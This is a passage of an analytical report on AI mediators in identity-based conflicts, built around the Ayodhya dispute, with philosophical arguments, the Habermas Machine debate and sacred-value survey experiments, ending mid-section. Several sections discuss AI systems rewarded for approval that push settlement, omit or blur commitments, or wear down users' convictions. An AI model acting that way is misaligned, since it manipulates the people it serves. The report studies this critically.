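# AI Mediators, Identity-Based Conflict and Moral Disagreement

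## Identity-based conflict, sacred values and the task of a mediator

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties who disagree by drafting statements, rewording messages or proposing terms. Developers have tried such systems on policy questions, arguments between strangers and, more recently, identity-based conflicts, in which the parties' claims express who they believe they are as a nation, faith or community. In these conflicts, a system that is good at finding wording everyone will approve may serve people badly if the wording wins approval by leaving out what they disagree about. Judging whether a system serves them well requires some understanding of what these conflicts consist of and what a mediator owes the people in them.

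One example is the dispute over a holy site at Ayodhya, in northern India. Many Hindus believe the god Ram was born there. Muslims had a mosque on the site, the Babri Masjid, from the sixteenth century until a Hindu crowd tore it down in December 1992. The disputed plot measures 2.77 acres. According to The Week (2019), the Allahabad High Court ordered in 2010 that it be divided equally among three claimants: the Sunni Waqf Board, which administers Muslim endowments; the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order; and Ram Lalla, the infant Ram, whom Indian law treats as a person able to own land. Fourteen appeals followed. The Supreme Court tried mediation, which failed. According to Rai (2019), in *The Ayodhya Dispute in India*, five judges unanimously gave the whole plot to Ram Lalla on 9 November 2019 and ordered that Muslims receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque.

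Two communities can bargain over much of what they want from such a place. Access hours, stallholders' income and the cost of a building are interests, some of which a party would give up for enough of something else. A sacred value is a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for any material benefit. Researchers usually identify one by asking whether any benefit would make a person give way, and survey experiments have found that offers of money can harden the refusal. Sacred values need not be religious; Gandhi, for example, made salt one during the campaign against British rule.

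After the verdict, the Waqf Board's lawyer, Zafaryab Jilani, said that "even 500 acres is unacceptable", according to the headline of The Statesman's *What is five acres?* If the Board's interest had been in land, a hundredfold increase would at least have been worth discussing. The refusal also rested on a legal principle. The India Forum (2020) explains that a mosque is waqf, or endowed, property, which nobody may barter, give away, sell or transfer. The obstacle on the Hindu side was just as firm, since another plot cannot replace a birthplace. A representative of either community who signed the ground away could expect to be accused of betrayal.

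A mediator should still be slow to take such refusals at face value. Hard bargainers also say "no price is high enough", and members of a community rarely all agree. Iqbal Ansari, one of the Muslim litigants, said after the verdict that he respected it, and the Waqf Board accepted the five acres in February 2020. That may show that the claim was negotiable after all, or only that people who have lost in court accept what the court gives them.

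It is also uncertain how much of a holy place the refusal covers. Breger (2021) observes that many on both sides of the dispute over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims know as the Haram al-Sharif, see sovereignty as all or nothing. The anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, is less pessimistic about land, arguing that people think of it differently from a house of worship or a cemetery, whose boundaries are clear. If Sosis is right, a mediator at Ayodhya had the least room to negotiate over the building's footprint and more over the streets around it.

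### What a mediator may and may not do

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute to communicate, negotiate and make their own decisions. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, the mediator has "no authority to impose a solution on the parties", in the words of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. Taking part is voluntary. According to the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which covers conflicts between and within states, consent can come in stages, apply to only some issues, and later lapse. Agreement is also optional. Under a draft code for the International Mediation Institute (IMI, 2024), the parties reach one "when they choose to do so".

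The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, are based on self-determination, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. A mediator must not undermine self-determination for the sake of "higher settlement rates", and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. The associations evidently expected that mediators whose income depends on settlements would push for them. An AI system whose training rewards approval is in a similar position to a mediator whose fee depends on the result. Whether such a system pushes people has to be tested, but the associations had reason to worry about the incentive before anyone had measured its effect.

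The Ayodhya mediation was weak on consent from the start. The Supreme Court ordered it in March 2019 over the objections of some key parties, according to Business Insider India's *All the important milestones in the Ayodhya case since 1992*. The panel consisted of a retired judge, a spiritual teacher and a lawyer who specialised in mediation. Rediff's *Ayodhya mediation fails, daily hearing from Aug 6* (2019) reported that about four months of proceedings produced no settlement. A comment in Lokmat Times' *Mediation in Ayodhya dispute never got going* (2019) says that "the parties were never ready for mediation" and that the court had imposed it on them. Willing parties might still have failed to settle, but the failure is poor evidence about what mediation can do with sacred values because consent, one of mediation's basic conditions, was missing.

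A mediator must also be impartial, which means running a fair process and having no material stake in the outcome. An impartial mediator can still have values. The United Nations expects its mediators to say openly that they cannot endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, and to keep the option of withdrawing if the parties negotiate in bad faith or the emerging deal conflicts with international law. Mediators do not always meet the standard of impartiality in practice. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, studied eight cases, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan, and analysed the mediators as actors with interests of their own. Parties sometimes accept such a mediator because it has power. Users of an AI mediator may reasonably ask what interests its developer has.

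Mediators work in two broad styles. In facilitative mediation, the mediator arranges the agenda, asks questions and restates what each side has said, but the parties come up with the terms. In evaluative mediation, the mediator assesses the claims and proposes terms. At Ayodhya, a facilitator might have asked each delegation to explain to the other what the ground meant to it, while an evaluator might have proposed a temple on the plot and a mosque nearby. Many mediators do some of both, and so do AI systems, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. Softening an angry message is more or less facilitative. But a system that writes a group statement, a text intended to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse, is proposing terms, even if its designers think of the text as a summary.

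There is some evidence that a mediator's style affects whether the results last. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared facilitation, formulation (the mediator drafts proposals) and manipulation (the mediator adds pressure or inducements) in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and help end the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension lastingly. Mediators choose a style to suit the crisis, so the comparison cannot establish cause, but it suggests that formal agreements are a poor measure of whether the parties get on better afterwards.

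### Disagreements without a principled middle

Some disagreements are hard to mediate in either style. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of them with seven marks. Incompatible views clash, typically over something that needs a single policy (collision). The disagreement persists under good conditions for resolving it, and often after a decision (intransigence). Feelings run high because the views have become part of people's identities, so even a proposed compromise can seem to threaten their existence (intensity). Positions move towards opposite poles (polarisation), people try to keep the other side's view out of public discussion (censure), and the dispute disrupts whole communities (social disruption). The parties also disagree about what counts as evidence and whom to trust (contested epistemologies).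 A disagreement need not have all seven marks, and most of them come in degrees.

The Ayodhya dispute has most of these features, including the last. The Supreme Court relied on an archaeological report to conclude that the mosque had not been built on vacant land. Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a Muslim political party, called the verdict a victory of faith over facts, as reported in Scroll.in's *Ayodhya case*. Further excavation would probably not have brought the two sides together, because they also disagreed about how much an older structure under the mosque should matter.

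*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that these disagreements typically have no principled middle ground on which the parties could be expected to converge. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, who built the prototype chatbot CONSIDER for such topics, mean this partly as description, since the parties start from different foundational values, and partly as a norm, since convergence may be the wrong thing to ask for where coherent moral outlooks support both sides. The High Court's three-way division of 2010 is an example. Nothing in either faith explains why one third of a birthplace, or one third of a mosque, would be the right amount, although the division was numerically moderate and many commentators welcomed it as conciliatory.

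People whose claims are incompatible, in the sense that no arrangement could satisfy both even if everyone understood them correctly, may still find terms for living in the same town. Lyreskog and colleagues observe that collision is less of a problem where people with opposed views live apart or have found some practical way to coexist. They also argue that a disagreement is radical because of its social setting more than its topic. Even the quarrel in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to crack could qualify in a society where the egg had come to symbolise tradition or autonomy. A radical disagreement can also fade over a generation.

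### How a mediation can end

"Agreement" covers several results that differ a good deal in what the parties have actually accepted. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Outcome | What the parties accept | What it could mean at Ayodhya |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The same conclusion, which each side thinks right | Both communities come to believe that the plot should be a shared place of prayer |
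| Compromise | Terms that give each side less than it thinks right | Each takes part of the plot and still believes that the whole belongs to it |
| Modus vivendi | Terms of coexistence, without agreement on the values behind them | Rules for processions, prayer times and policing, with both claims to the ground still standing |
| Agreement on procedure only | A way of deciding the question, or of postponing it | Both promise to abide by a court's ruling |
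| Agreed record of disagreement | An accurate account of where they differ and why | A joint text states both claims in words that each side recognises as its own |

Common ground can support any of these outcomes. It consists of propositions that the parties accept in order to continue dealing with each other, whether or not anyone holds them deeply. Diplomatic practice respects the more modest outcomes. When a comprehensive settlement looks out of reach, the United Nations advises mediators to establish the minimum that would let the parties deal with the remaining questions peacefully, and to include mechanisms for returning to those questions. The practical difficulty for an AI system is that an approval score does not distinguish between these outcomes. A participant who clicks "agree" may be convinced, may accept reluctantly, or may want to be finished.

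### Flattening

A mediator can also lose a disagreement without resolving it. The working term for this is flattening, and it takes four forms.

Omission means leaving a commitment out of the text. Suppose a system drafts a statement for Ayodhya saying that both communities revere the site and want peace in the town. Nearly everyone would approve of it. But the draft leaves out the dispute, because it does not mention that a mob destroyed the Muslims' mosque or that many Hindus believe a god was born on that ground.

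Vague wording keeps the commitment in the text but lets each side read it differently. One side may take a promise to honour "the sacred character of the site" to refer to a temple, while the other takes it to refer to a mosque. The United Nations wants agreements to be as precise as possible, because the parties will have to renegotiate every unclear point when they carry the agreement out. Diplomats sometimes choose ambiguity deliberately to gain time, which does less harm when both sides know the wording is ambiguous than when each has mistaken it for a promise.

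Pricing means treating a commitment as something to be traded. Owaisi took the award of five acres this way, saying "We don't need five acres of land as donation" and asking not to be patronised. Whether the court's order was pricing is debatable, because the judges by that stage were deciding a case, and a court may intend land as redress for a wrong. A mediator who offered five acres and then raised the offer to ten would much more clearly be pricing.

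The fourth form, weakened conviction, is a change in the person rather than the text. A worshipper might rate her community's claim to the site at 7 out of 7, spend an hour with a patient and articulate chatbot, and then rate it at 4. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues discuss a shift of the same size on an immigration scale and point out that its cause cannot be determined from the number alone. The person may have reconsidered, or she may equally have grown tired, given in to social pressure or deferred to something that sounded authoritative.

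If she did reconsider, nothing has gone wrong. Changing her mind for reasons is not flattening, however large the change and whichever side it favours. She may have found the archaeological report stronger than she had expected, or concluded that her own tradition allows a place of worship to be moved. She could say afterwards what persuaded her, and would probably still hold the new view a month later. Both are rough tests, and a study can't apply them using only before-and-after ratings, which are often all it collects.

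The evidence on whether AI mediators help in such conflicts, and whether they oversimplify them, comes from philosophical argument, survey experiments with people living through violent conflicts, the history of peace negotiations, analysis of the algorithms, controlled trials of AI mediators, audits of how faithfully models represent dissent, and a few field cases.

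## Philosophical arguments for and against seeking agreement

Flattening a disagreement does harm only if the disagreement contained something worth keeping. Philosophers differ over how much of value disagreements usually contain and what people who disagree owe one another. Most of them wrote about citizens of a single state, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to communities that barely accept each other's presence.

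### Reasons that everyone affected could accept

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe recounts in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), everyone must have the same chance to speak and to question, and anyone may challenge the topic or the rules of the discussion. Because Habermas's principle requires only that people could agree, a norm can be justified without their actual agreement, and agreement obtained through threats or exhaustion would not justify it.

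A mediator at Ayodhya might ask whether Muslims could freely accept a general rule that a god's birthplace outranks a mosque's long possession, and whether Hindus could accept the reverse. Probably neither could. The mediator would know that neither rule had been justified to everyone, but would have no third rule to offer. Habermas leaves room for compromise in such cases. On his account, parties to a consensus accept it for the same reasons, while parties to a compromise may each have their own.

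Because of this principle, many readers take Habermas to be the philosopher of consensus. In *What Jürgen Habermas leaves behind*, written on Habermas's death, Müller (2026) mentions the long-standing complaint that his work is too rationalist and too attached to agreement. Habermas thought this a misunderstanding. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) argues that public debate should be judged by the quality of the contributions, "not by the goal of a consensus, which is in ...". Speakers aim to convince each other and must be open to being convinced, but "to argue is to contradict", and people who could not say no to each other would learn nothing. In *Jurgen Habermas. The New Digital Public Sphere*, Ceppa (2022) reads the theory as holding that politics aims at legitimate majority decisions rather than the factual consensus of a modus vivendi.

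Citizens do need to agree on one thing beforehand, the constitution. Habermas says that without it, an outvoted minority would have no reason to submit to the majority, even temporarily. This is a serious limitation for identity-based conflicts. The litigants at Ayodhya at least shared a Supreme Court, but two nations that both claim a city may share no court, parliament or electorate, and they are often fighting about who counts as "the people" who should decide. Habermas answers that the more varied a society is, the more its members must make up for the missing background agreement by forming opinions together in public. That may be right as a long-term aim. But Habermas also says that citizens must come to see political adversaries as opponents and no longer as enemies, and he estimates that West Germany needed half a century after the Nazi era to acquire a liberal political culture,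 which is longer than a mediator usually has.

In *Happy Birthday Jürgen Habermas*, Finlayson reports the philosopher Raymond Geuss's charge that *Verständigung*, Habermas's German word for reaching understanding, blurs being understood with being accepted. Finlayson finds it odd to suppose that Habermas, who put so much work into a theory of meaning, never noticed the difference. Whoever is right, a mediator should keep the two apart, because a Hindu pilgrim can understand exactly what the loss of the mosque meant to Muslims and still oppose rebuilding it on the same ground.

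### Agreeing on less

Other defenders of agreement seek it only on basic principles. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls starts from the fact that free people will continue to hold different religious and philosophical views. They can still share basic principles of justice if each person accepts those principles for reasons found in their own outlook. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. A Muslim, a Hindu and an atheist might all support equal freedom of worship, the first two for different religious reasons and the third out of respect for persons.

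Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, such as the truce between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win. An overlapping consensus would survive a shift in power because each side would still have its own moral reasons for keeping to it. Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus as people came to value the arrangement.

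An overlapping consensus, however, covers only constitutional basics, which do not determine who should get a disputed 2.77-acre site. It also includes only "reasonable" outlooks, whose holders will offer fair terms and keep to them. Mouffe objects that whoever separates the reasonable from the unreasonable is making a political choice and presenting it as neutral. Rawls would reply that any society must draw this line somewhere, since nobody can rely on fair terms with people who would drop them on gaining power. This reply is convincing for people who reject toleration, but less so for those who accept coexistence yet will not state their claims in terms that outsiders share. Identity-based conflicts involve many people of the second kind.

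Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), expect moral conflict to last and advise citizens to economise on disagreement. When several reasons would support the same position, citizens should pick the one that rejects least of what their opponents believe. A Hindu litigant could base a claim on continuous worship at the site without adding that Muslims are the heirs of invaders. People can follow this advice without giving up or hiding a conviction.

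Economising on moral disagreement can still lead a speaker to omit something important. A Muslim litigant who relied only on the property deeds would give less offence, but would also leave out the demolition, which for many Muslims was the central wrong. Gutmann and Thompson can answer that the speaker decides what to leave unsaid and can bring it up later. That answer does not work for an AI system that drafts on the speaker's behalf. If the system leaves out the demolition because the other side will dislike the reference, the system has decided which of the speaker's grievances to omit.

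The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people can also need less agreement because they often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. People who think humans have duties to nature and people who think an obscure plant may yield a medicine can vote for the same law to protect endangered species. Judges do something similar when they decide a case narrowly. The losing side loses the case, but the state doesn't also declare its deepest beliefs false.

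Agreements of this kind state clear terms and omit only the reasons, so they are nearly the opposite of vague wording, though the two look similar. Both communities at Ayodhya could accept that a procession must end by nine o'clock, and neither would misunderstand the other. (Sunstein also discusses agreement on abstractions whose application remains open, as in many constitutions, which is much closer to vagueness.) The approach fails when the reason is part of what a party wants. Some Muslims might have found the five acres that Owaisi rejected as a donation more acceptable as redress, so a text that granted the land without giving a reason would have left out what they cared about.

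### Values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays that real human values, such as liberty and equality, can conflict, that no formula ranks them for every case, and that choosing between them can mean an irreparable loss. This view differs from relativism because Berlin thought people could understand, and even admire, values they did not live by. If he is right, a lasting moral disagreement need not show that one side is confused or badly informed, and further discussion may only make the conflict clearer.

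How far the point extends depends on what "no common measure" means. Bernard Williams distinguished several versions in *Conflicts of Values* (1979). He agreed that there is no single currency for settling every conflict, but thought it too strong to say that reason can never settle any. In earlier work, he argued that when two obligations conflict and a person rightly acts on one, the other remains. The person still has reason for regret and may owe something to whoever lost out.

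Incommensurable values do not rule out compromise. People choose between such values all the time, and Berlin favoured trade-offs and uneasy balances. Arguments from incommensurability apply better to how a settlement is worded. However the land at Ayodhya was allocated, it would be false to say that both communities' deepest hopes for the site had been honoured, but the parties could truthfully record what each had lost. The arguments also give a reason to distrust a single approval scale. One worshipper may rate a draft 1 out of 7 because signing it would be a betrayal, and another may give the same rating because the prose is clumsy. Adding up the ratings treats the two objections as equal.

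### What a consensus can hide

Mouffe makes the stronger claim that a fully inclusive rational consensus is impossible. Habermas's followers think the obstacles to an ideal discussion are practical, such as people's inability to set aside their own interests. Mouffe thinks the obstacle is inherent in politics, because a group becomes a "we" by distinguishing itself from a "they", and any settlement reflects who had power when the parties made it. Calling the settlement rational then hides the exclusion and makes the losers look unreasonable when they complain. Mouffe also thinks that deliberative theorists neglect passion and collective identity. Mouffe's alternative, agonistic pluralism, aims to turn enemies into adversaries who share a commitment to liberty and equality but fight over what these require.

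The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* applies a related worry to language models. The models could help find points of agreement among people's beliefs, but deliberative approaches tend to assume that there are no organised factions competing for power. A statement that satisfied every worshipper in a sample might still fail in the town if the organisations on each side were not involved.

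Mouffe and Habermas may be closer than this suggests. Both want people to treat each other as opponents rather than enemies, and *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (Knops 2012) proposes a way to reconcile the two approaches. Both also leave unclear how enemies would become opponents. Mouffe's adversaries already accept liberty and equality, and Mouffe says little about why enemies would start to accept them or what should happen if they refuse. If every consensus excludes someone, exclusion alone is not enough to condemn a particular text. A critic has to say who is missing from it and whether those people have any way to reopen it.

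In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives other reasons for protecting dissent, based on three cases. The unpopular opinion may be true, and people who silence it assume they cannot be wrong. It may be false, but people who never have to defend the accepted view come to hold it as a prejudice and no longer fully understand what it means. Most often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth, and the unpopular opinion supplies what the popular one lacks.

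A group statement silences nobody, but it can have a milder version of the effect Mill attributed to suppression if officials read the statement and never see the dissent behind it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe a similar problem in AI development. When data labellers disagree, for instance about which posts count as hate speech, developers who adopt the majority's answer may discard the judgement of those who know most. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that only relevant disagreement deserves protection, so someone still has to decide what is relevant.

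Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and that the people who benefit from the clash are the calmer bystanders. A town that has recently seen killings may have few such bystanders. In identity-based conflicts, Mill's argument therefore supports keeping an accurate record of both positions more clearly than it supports making the parties argue face to face.

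### Living together without agreeing

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argues that the plurality of values is a reason to stop seeking moral consensus. People with conflicting ways of life need common institutions in which to negotiate, but not common values. Peace serves some interests of nearly every way of life, so each side can find its own reasons to coexist. On this view, the sixteenth-century truce that Rawls found inadequate was an achievement.

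Rawls's worry still applies, because terms that rest on a balance of power may not last once that balance shifts. Gray can reply that all terms need renegotiating and that a moral consensus can break down too. This reply has some force, but it offers little comfort to the weaker party, which will have to renegotiate from a worse position. Gray also has little to offer a movement that prefers victory to peace, because a modus vivendi needs parties who would rather coexist on poor terms than keep fighting.

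Gray sets minimum standards that any acceptable regime must meet, and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit has tried to say exactly which agreements fall below them. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), Margalit defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. He argues that nobody should make such an agreement, whatever the benefits. One of his main examples is the American constitution's accommodation of slavery, which harmed enslaved people who had no part in making it.

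Margalit deliberately keeps this category narrow. He otherwise thinks that peace can justify an unjust compromise, and many of the settlements that critics call shameful would fall outside the category. Neither community at Ayodhya would have created an inhuman regime by giving up the disputed land. A party may have excellent reasons to refuse such terms, but Margalit's absolute prohibition does not apply simply because the matter is sacred to that party.

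### The dispute over the Habermas Machine

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a working system to which these arguments apply. Participants write their opinions privately, and the system drafts group statements and selects one by predicting how each person would rank them. The developers said they chose the name because Habermas had expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Habermas had not approved the name. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) describes an article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung of 16 April 2025 in which Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

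Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement such a system produces. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of deliberation rather than its goal (*telos*), in the sense that people who are not open to agreement are only manoeuvring. Habermas's text largely supports Volpe. The developers' reading has some basis in the principle about valid norms, but that principle concerns what people could accept after arguing with one another, and the machine's participants never meet.

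*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) examines the norms that the developers built into the published design. Participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to rank. An AI model generated the trial questions from the developers' examples, and the developers then removed those they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. Participants do not exchange arguments with one another, so that cannot be why they change their minds. The process always finishes with a group statement, so it cannot end with the finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable.

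The last criticism is the most important for a mediator, because an honest mediator must sometimes report exactly that. Some of the others are weaker. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that users could choose their own questions. The charge that the designers define fairness in a utilitarian way, by maximising average approval, fits a 2022 predecessor better than the later system, which combines predicted rankings in a simulated election. The underlying complaint still applies, because both methods take people's preferences as they stand, whereas deliberation should let people revise their preferences in response to reasons.

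Other critics worry about how the machine appears to its users. Joshua Cohen, one of the deliberative theorists whom Mouffe criticises, and Henrik Kugelberg wrote a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by a research group on AI and normative theory, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, and that perceived objectivity may have affected how participants judged the statements. Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls perceived neutrality both a strength and a risk, because people may examine a text less closely if they think it is impartial. Sætra fears an "illusion of consensus" in which the wording changes but the tension remains. Human mediators also receive undeserved trust, but a party can ask a human mediator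 why a sentence is there and may get an honest answer.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets out the developers' own view. It is only partly a reply to these critics, since the developers first presented it in April 2025 and address only Sætra. They write that common ground can be a statement such as "We believe ABC", or one that the group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They connect the second form with Gutmann and Thompson's economising and Mouffe's legitimate differences, and suggest that it could prepare for a vote or a negotiation. They describe the machine's texts as proposals that people may reject.

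This answers much of the theoretical objection, because a group statement can record a disagreement. It is a weaker defence of the existing system, whose statements in the 2024 trials took the "We believe" form. A system that selects for endorsement will produce statements that record disagreement only if people endorse them more. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Mouffe would also ask who decides what counts as X and what counts as Y. A draft saying that the communities at Ayodhya "disagree about the site's history" could make the demolition of 1992, which nobody disputes, seem a matter of opinion.

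### Blurring a disagreement to stop violence

Suppose fighting over a religious procession has killed people every day for a week. Both sides would sign a text that keeps the procession to its "customary route", but each has a different street in mind. A precise text would fail, and several of the philosophers above give reasons to accept the vague one. Berlin thought the first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering. Williams called securing order and safety the first political question, because people must settle it before they can settle any other. Margalit would allow the text because it would not lead to an inhuman regime.

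One objection to ambiguous wording is that when the procession comes round again next year, each side will accuse the other of breaking its word. Another is that it fails to respect the people who sign it, because someone who misses the ambiguity gives something up without deciding to, unlike someone who knowingly compromises. That second objection disappears if both delegations know that the phrase has two readings and choose it anyway, preferably with a date for returning to the question. Stopping the killing can then justify the vagueness, and nobody at the table has deceived anyone else.

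It follows that the parties should decide, and that a mediator who proposes an ambiguous phrase should tell them it is ambiguous. This is difficult when telling them would wreck the deal. Keeping quiet might save lives, and an absolute rule against it is hard to defend to the families of the people who would die. But the mediator would be risking other people's claims on a guess about what would happen. An AI system has another reason to be candid, because it may be drafting texts in thousands of disputes, and users who discovered one hidden ambiguity would have grounds to suspect all its other texts.

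Leaving the decision to "the parties" is complicated. Delegates may understand the ambiguity while their followers do not, and some leaders will want this so that each can announce a victory at home. The people most likely to be killed may have no delegate. Consent given under bombardment is also doubtful evidence that the terms are fair. Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power does not help justify it if that power produced the acceptance. A besieged community may be wise to sign, but a mediator should not later cite the signature as proof of fairness.

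### Tests for a mediator

The arguments support six questions that one could put to any mediator, human or artificial:

- Does each party recognise its own claim in the text, including the reasons it cares about most? Only the party can answer this, and a high average approval rate does not answer it.
- Can the process end in a recorded disagreement without anyone treating it as a failure? *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes asking whether participants recognise the agreements or disagreements as legitimate, which allows for either ending.
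- Would each party still sign after hearing how the other reads every important phrase?
- Would each party keep to the terms if it became the stronger one?
- Who bears the costs without having taken part, and do the terms leave anyone subject to cruelty or humiliation?
- Would the participants still endorse the text if they understood how the mediator had chosen it?

A good settlement might not pass all of them. A ceasefire will often fail the question about power, and the parties may still be right to sign it. Some of the questions are also easier to answer than others. Researchers can show participants the other side's reading of a phrase and ask again whether they approve, but nobody can observe in advance how a party will behave once it is stronger.

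Philosophical argument cannot establish how often people endorse a statement without noticing what it omits, whether knowing how the system works would change their ratings, or whether a truce with vague terms tends to last longer than one with precise terms. It also cannot establish whether a particular community would ever accept a compromise over something it calls sacred, because that depends on how its members respond to an actual offer.

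## Survey experiments on compromise over sacred values

Psychologists have studied reactions to proposed compromises over sacred values since the 1990s, first by asking American students to judge imaginary transactions and later by asking Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians to judge imaginary peace deals. None of the participants had the power to agree to a real deal. But the peace-deal experiments randomly assigned people to read different versions of a deal, so the researchers can say with some confidence how an extra payment or an apology changed people's reactions.

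### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for money, comfort or another ordinary good. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as difficult. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, explain why the question offends. Part of being a loyal friend is not putting a price on the friendship, so someone who calculates one has already damaged the friendship, however high the price.

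In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists, from libertarians to Marxists, to judge five routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On an index built from seven-point ratings, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. The dozen libertarians barely objected to any of the purchases, which suggests that the taboo depends more on a community's morality than on the goods. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they read the list before being asked (about 5.6 out of 7, against 4.4 for those asked first). Thinking about taboo trades may have made them want to reaffirm their values, though Tetlock and colleagues concede that the list may also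 have made the threat look more real.

Their second experiment compared taboo trade-offs with tragic ones, in which two sacred values conflict. The 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Participants who read the tragic version were less outraged when Robert thought long and hard (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37). Those who read the taboo version were more outraged after long thought (4.48) than after a quick decision (3.23), and they judged him more harshly for hesitating even when he chose to save Johnny.

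A delegate whose community is watching is in much the same position as Robert. If a generous offer is a payment for something sacred, a mediator who suggests taking it home to think about may harm the delegate, because the community may resent the delegate for considering the offer as much as for the answer.

However, Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert might say, for example, that the new equipment would save other children, so that the choice is between Johnny's life and other lives rather than between his life and money. Results like these led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people will compromise on them if the losses from refusing or the gains from compromising are large enough. Tetlock and colleagues had already warned that a community's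 declarations are only stated preferences, which its members' choices may contradict.

### Peace deals with and without a sweetener

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, doubted that students' reactions to unrealistic scenarios could settle the matter. They ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Under a two-state agreement, many settlers would have to leave their homes, and refugees might lose the right of return, their claim to go back to former homes in what is now Israel.

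All the participants opposed the compromises. Participants counted as moral absolutists if they ruled out a compromise however great the benefit to their own people. Of the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. So were 54% of the students about both Jerusalem and the right of return, and about 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

In each experiment, a third of the participants read a deal for a two-state solution that asked their side for a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

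| Participants | Compromise in all three versions | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers, on land | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
| Settlers, on recognition | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but absorbs no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, without war or terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
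| Refugees, on return | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces the right to the West Bank that it holds sacred |
| Refugees, on recognition | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, without Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
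| Students, on recognition | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students, on Jerusalem | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel renounces the right to the West Bank that it holds sacred |

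The plain version of the settlers' land deal already said that Israel would absorb no refugees, so adding a symbolic Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would not change the material terms. If settlers objected less to the version with the renunciation, better material terms could not be the reason.

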